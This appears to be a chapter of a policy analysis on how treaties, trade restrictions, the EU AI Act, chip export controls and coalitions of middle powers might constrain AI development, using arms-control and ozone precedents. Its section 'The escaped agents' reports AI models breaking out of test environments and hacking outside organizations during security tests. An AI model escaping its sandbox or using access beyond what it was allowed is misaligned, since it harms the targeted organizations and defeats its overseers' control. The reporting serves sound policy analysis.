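Five countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty, the first members to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia, which has never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, according to The National. That is more than a quarter of the 55 million that members have destroyed since the treaty began. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028.

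Ukraine cannot lawfully leave the Mine Ban Treaty during a war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new mines, including drone-delivered types.

The five countries, all bordering Russia, complied with the treaty while they thought they had little need for mines, and left once Russia made compliance look dangerous. Supporters of the treaty had hoped for the opposite effect, that its members' example would change the behavior of outsiders. An AI accord among middle powers could lose members in the same way if the leading states' systems began to threaten its members' security or economies.

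#### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Mines Action Canada knows of no confirmed case of a country using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after joining the convention against them. The main setback among members was Lithuania's withdrawal in March 2025, although it had never owned any cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Forty-seven countries condemned the decision.

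The war in Ukraine was a harder test of the convention's influence on outsiders. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the war. The United States announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. President Biden called the first transfer a difficult decision and said Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. Britain and other members of the convention said they discouraged the weapons but kept arming Ukraine alongside the United States. In 2026 the United States and Turkey disclosed plans for further transfers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026).

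Wan and colleagues argue that the convention damages the reputations of countries that use these weapons. Biden's discomfort supports this, but he evidently found the damage tolerable.

Stigma did affect one American company, Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions. It announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, after orders had fallen and campaigners had pressed its investors. The US government later found another supplier in Israel, which signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) notes that Israel had said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them.

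The nuclear ban has had the least effect on states that have not joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none is known to have given up a warhead because of the treaty. Some banks and pension funds refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, but governments pay for those weapons and can usually find other contractors.

Landmines have few uses, and campaigners could show the harm they did with photographs of victims. Campaigners would find it hard to stigmatize training an AI model above some cap, because the model might help millions of people before it harmed anyone. Stigma might work better against a narrower practice with fewer defenders, such as letting software choose human targets without a check. It could also influence AI companies through their staff, who are hard to replace and could easily leave for other jobs.

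### A test ban that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026).

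Countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests by 1996. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested, fewer than a dozen times in total. The United States and China have therefore observed a test ban for 30 years, though neither has ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only partly explains why the major nuclear powers stopped testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. After more than 1,000 tests, American scientists could maintain their warheads with computer models and laboratory experiments, so a ban mostly protected an American lead. China had carried out only 45 tests and had more to gain from continuing. Its last test was in July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature. That timing is consistent with the treaty having constrained China, although China may also have finished the tests it needed.

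Each nuclear power also knows that a test would free its rivals to test. A worldwide monitoring network can detect even a fairly small explosion, so a country could not expect to gain a large advantage by testing in secret. States can hold back under these conditions without inspectors, punishment or a treaty in force.

The halt in nuclear testing may not last much longer. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), Trump accused Russia and China of testing in late 2025, which they deny, and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Russia said it would test only if the United States did so first. At the end of August 2026, the United Nations was still warning about the possible consequences if any state resumed testing.

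The United States and China could try something similar for AI, with each promising to stay within a limit on training compute as long as the other did. This would not need approval from the Senate, which rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. But training runs, unlike nuclear tests, do not produce seismic waves, so each government would need another way to detect a breach quickly. A model trained in secret would also be worth far more to its owner than one more nuclear test is to the United States.

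### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. CFCs were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and a country that stayed out could have made them cheaply for everyone else. The treaty therefore phased in restrictions on trade with countries that had not joined.

| Date | Restriction on trade with non-parties |
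|---|---|
| From 1990 | Parties may not import CFCs from them |
| From 1993 | Parties may not export CFCs to them |
| From 1993 | Parties may not import products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators |
| To decide by 1994 | Whether to ban products made with CFCs that no longer contain any, such as circuit boards |

Non-parties that could show they met the treaty's limits were exempt, so the restrictions targeted a country's conduct more than its refusal to ratify. The parties decided against the last measure because customs officers could not tell which solvent a factory had used to clean a circuit board.

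By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett attributes much of the treaty's wide participation to its trade restrictions. His ten-state example from earlier shows how they could work. Joining a coalition that already restrains itself gives a state a benefit of 1 and costs it 3.5, so it loses 2.5. Suppose members now trade only with members, outsiders trade only with outsiders, and each trading partner is worth 1.

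| Existing members | Partners if the next state joins | Partners if it stays out | Net effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | +4.5 |

Without the trade restrictions, the stable coalition had only four members. With them it can include all ten states, but only if at least six join at the start. A seventh state then has reason to join, and the eighth has an even stronger one. Once there are seven members, none gains by leaving.

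The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until it had at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. The United States and the European Community could provide most of that share. The United States wanted the treaty, and DuPont, its largest manufacturer of the chemicals, was already working on substitutes.

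It also helped that poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and that, from 1990, a fund paid their costs of switching. China and India joined after that, in 1991 and 1992, so it is hard to say how much the trade restrictions influenced them. Both wanted the money and would have found it increasingly difficult to sell refrigerators abroad if they had stayed out.

The Montreal Protocol is a strong example of trade pressure, but the strongest economies applied that pressure to weaker ones. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by countries that accounted for two-thirds of global consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI accord without the United States could not meet a similar condition for computing power, because most known supercomputer capacity is on American territory. Trade restrictions would also cut members off from the best AI models, while the leading states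 would lose only some customers.

The circuit-board problem would make it hard to enforce a ban on products made with banned models. Border officials might stop a shipment of chips, and regulators might block a website that sells access to a banned model, but they could not reliably tell whether a banned model had helped to write accounting software or design a car part. A ban limited to the models themselves would be easier to enforce, and the European Union already has the power to impose one.

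### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

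The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training DeepSeek's V3 used fewer, but the European Commission can also add models below that threshold to the group.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

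No accord with the United States gives the European Commission the power to enforce its rules on American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic must comply with them because they want to sell in a rich market of about 450 million people. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the wider result the Brussels effect, in which companies follow European rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product would cost too much.

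This idea applies only partly to AI. Training a second model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about how developers train a model would tend to affect the version Americans use as well. Developers can much more easily limit where they release a model. In 2024 Meta kept one of its new models out of Europe, citing the uncertain rules there. A European ban on a product or feature may therefore change nothing in the United States.

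#### The escaped agents

The Commission's first major test concerns incidents in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the test environment, giving Claude access to the real internet.

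The European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. No formal case had begun by 4 December, although some news reports had called the October requests an investigation.

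The main legal question is whether the Act applied. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers these incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but applies if a model escapes and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission could also argue that the companies failed to assess their risks properly. Both have signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which may make it harder for them to argue that they had no obligations to Europe.

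#### Models that never go on sale

The official's reading would cover a model that escaped, but not necessarily one that stayed on its developer's computers. Suppose an American company trains a very capable model in Texas and uses it only to design its next models. Under the Act's preamble, a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market, as long as it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. If the company later sold Europeans a smaller model, the Act's full duties would apply to that model.

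The Commission might ask about the larger model while examining the smaller one, but its strongest penalty is to keep a product out of Europe, and the larger model is not a product. If the greatest danger comes from AI systems that build their own successors inside a company, European law may apply to that company only after the dangerous work is done. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, much as the Council of Europe's convention does.

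Any company will also do only so much to keep its European customers. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe might accept rules that cut its worldwide income by 5%. But it would probably leave Europe rather than accept a long pause in training that let rivals take most of its customers elsewhere.

European rules constrain a Chinese developer less if it publishes its models' weights, as Moonshot does. The Commission could restrict Moonshot's own service, but Europeans who had already downloaded a model could keep running it. Moonshot may also earn too little in Europe for a ban to matter much.

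The United States could respond on behalf of its companies. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the new cases to raise tensions. A large fine would show that the Commission is prepared to enforce the Act against companies whose government can respond with tariffs.

### The chip supply chain

The leading states depend on other countries more for chips than for customers. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make almost all the best AI chips, and that new chipmaking methods have historically taken decades to mature. A country that lost access to a main supplier could not replace it quickly.

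| Step | Main suppliers | What ties the supplier to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | They are American |
| Most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Its light source comes from California |
| Other tools and materials | Companies in Japan and the United States | Japan relies on American military protection |
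| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan relies on American weapons, and TSMC also has factories in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korea hosts American troops |
| Refining of rare earths and some other metals | Mostly companies in China | Few comparable ties |

The United States has used this structure against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so they apply to companies such as TSMC. Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions on chipmaking machines in 2023, under American pressure. ASML has never been able to sell its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government did not grant a license.

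Chinese companies found ways around the restrictions, including smuggling chips and renting them abroad. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets renting by requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such data centers. Moonshot has an interest in how people see these controls, so its forecast should be treated with some caution, but few AI accords could be credited with slowing a leading developer that much.

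The controls restrict what China can build, but they have not persuaded it to agree to any limit. They have given it a reason to develop its own chip industry, and it has responded with controls of its own. In October 2025 China announced broad restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended most of those restrictions for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip than before, with the US government taking a share of the revenue.

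No group of countries has comparable leverage over the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each in principle interrupt the supply of AI chips, but the Dutch company ASML could not build its machines without American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection against armed neighbors. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also belong to Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition led by the United States.

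A chip cutoff would also take time to work. If the world's known AI supercomputer capacity doubled in a year and none of the new chips went to the United States, the US share would fall from 75% to about 38%. But American companies would still have all their current chips and could keep training models on them with steadily better algorithms. China has more freedom to act against the United States than American allies do, but it would do so to win concessions for itself.

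### Coalitions of middle powers

If no single country can put enough pressure on a leading state, several might do so together. The mildest proposals are modeled on earlier weapons bans. Wan and colleagues want willing governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, with a deadline and majority votes, even though the largest military powers would not join. They expect the treaty's standards to spread. The landmine ban offers some support for this, since states that had not joined it still stopped exporting mines for many years. Autonomous weapons are less promising, because the leading militaries consider them increasingly important.

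*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes a more forceful plan. A coalition would ban its members from developing superintelligence and use trade restrictions against countries that refused to join, increasing the pressure as it grew. Its members would treat any attempt to build superintelligence, even by a superpower, as a threat to their own security. The plan resembles the Montreal Protocol's design, in which each new member makes staying out more expensive. But the coalition would have to reach the size at which other countries prefer joining to staying out, and do so without the United States, the economy that helped most in 1987.

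*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), co-written by Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers pool their money, researchers and computing power to build advanced AI together. A shared project would give them some protection if the United States cut off access to its models, as it did briefly in June 2026. It could also give them a place in negotiations, since the leading states would want limits on the newcomer. However, it would add another developer to the race, which would make a two-party agreement harder to maintain.

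#### Retaliation, dependence and defection

Suppose the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all want to slow American AI development. Chipmaking needs all three, so any one of them could do so by refusing to supply the United States. Suppose also that the slowdown would bring each of them a benefit of 2, and that American retaliation would do 3 in harm.

| | Cost to the state that refuses | Benefit to that state | Net result for that state |
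|---|---|---|---|
| One state refuses alone | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| All three refuse and share the cost equally | 1 | 2 | +1 |

Each of these states would prefer one of the others to refuse. They could all gain by acting together, but only if they shared the losses, and the United States would decide whom to punish. It could put a tariff on Dutch machines while offering South Korea a better trade deal. A coalition would therefore need a way to compensate whichever member was hit hardest, such as a common fund or joint tariffs. In 2023 the EU adopted a legal instrument for joint retaliation against economic coercion, but it has been reluctant to use it.

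Middle powers depend on the leading states for much more than chips. European governments and companies run many of their systems on American cloud services, and most European countries rely on NATO for their defense. China is the largest trading partner of many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The International Criminal Court could replace its Microsoft software, but Germany or Japan could not replace American military protection in the same way.

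Members would be tempted to defect even without threats. If most of them refused to host data centers for training models above a cap, one that agreed to host them could attract all the investment. Gulf states with cheap energy have already competed for such projects. A member might also leave because it feared for its security, as Poland did when it left the treaty banning landmines.

A coalition would also have to treat both leading states alike. China already cannot buy the best lithography machines, so a new embargo on American companies would mainly help China catch up. The United States would see it as hostile, and some coalition members would agree. Refusing to supply either country would avoid that problem but make opponents of both powerful states.

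These objections are much weaker against a small demand. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could join the EU in requiring any company that sells AI to their citizens to report serious incidents, including those that happen during internal tests. OpenAI or Moonshot could comply without falling behind a competitor, so the company would have little reason to leave those markets and its government would have little reason to retaliate. A demand to stop training would give both much stronger reasons to do so, and the coalition's members would have to decide how much retaliation they would accept.
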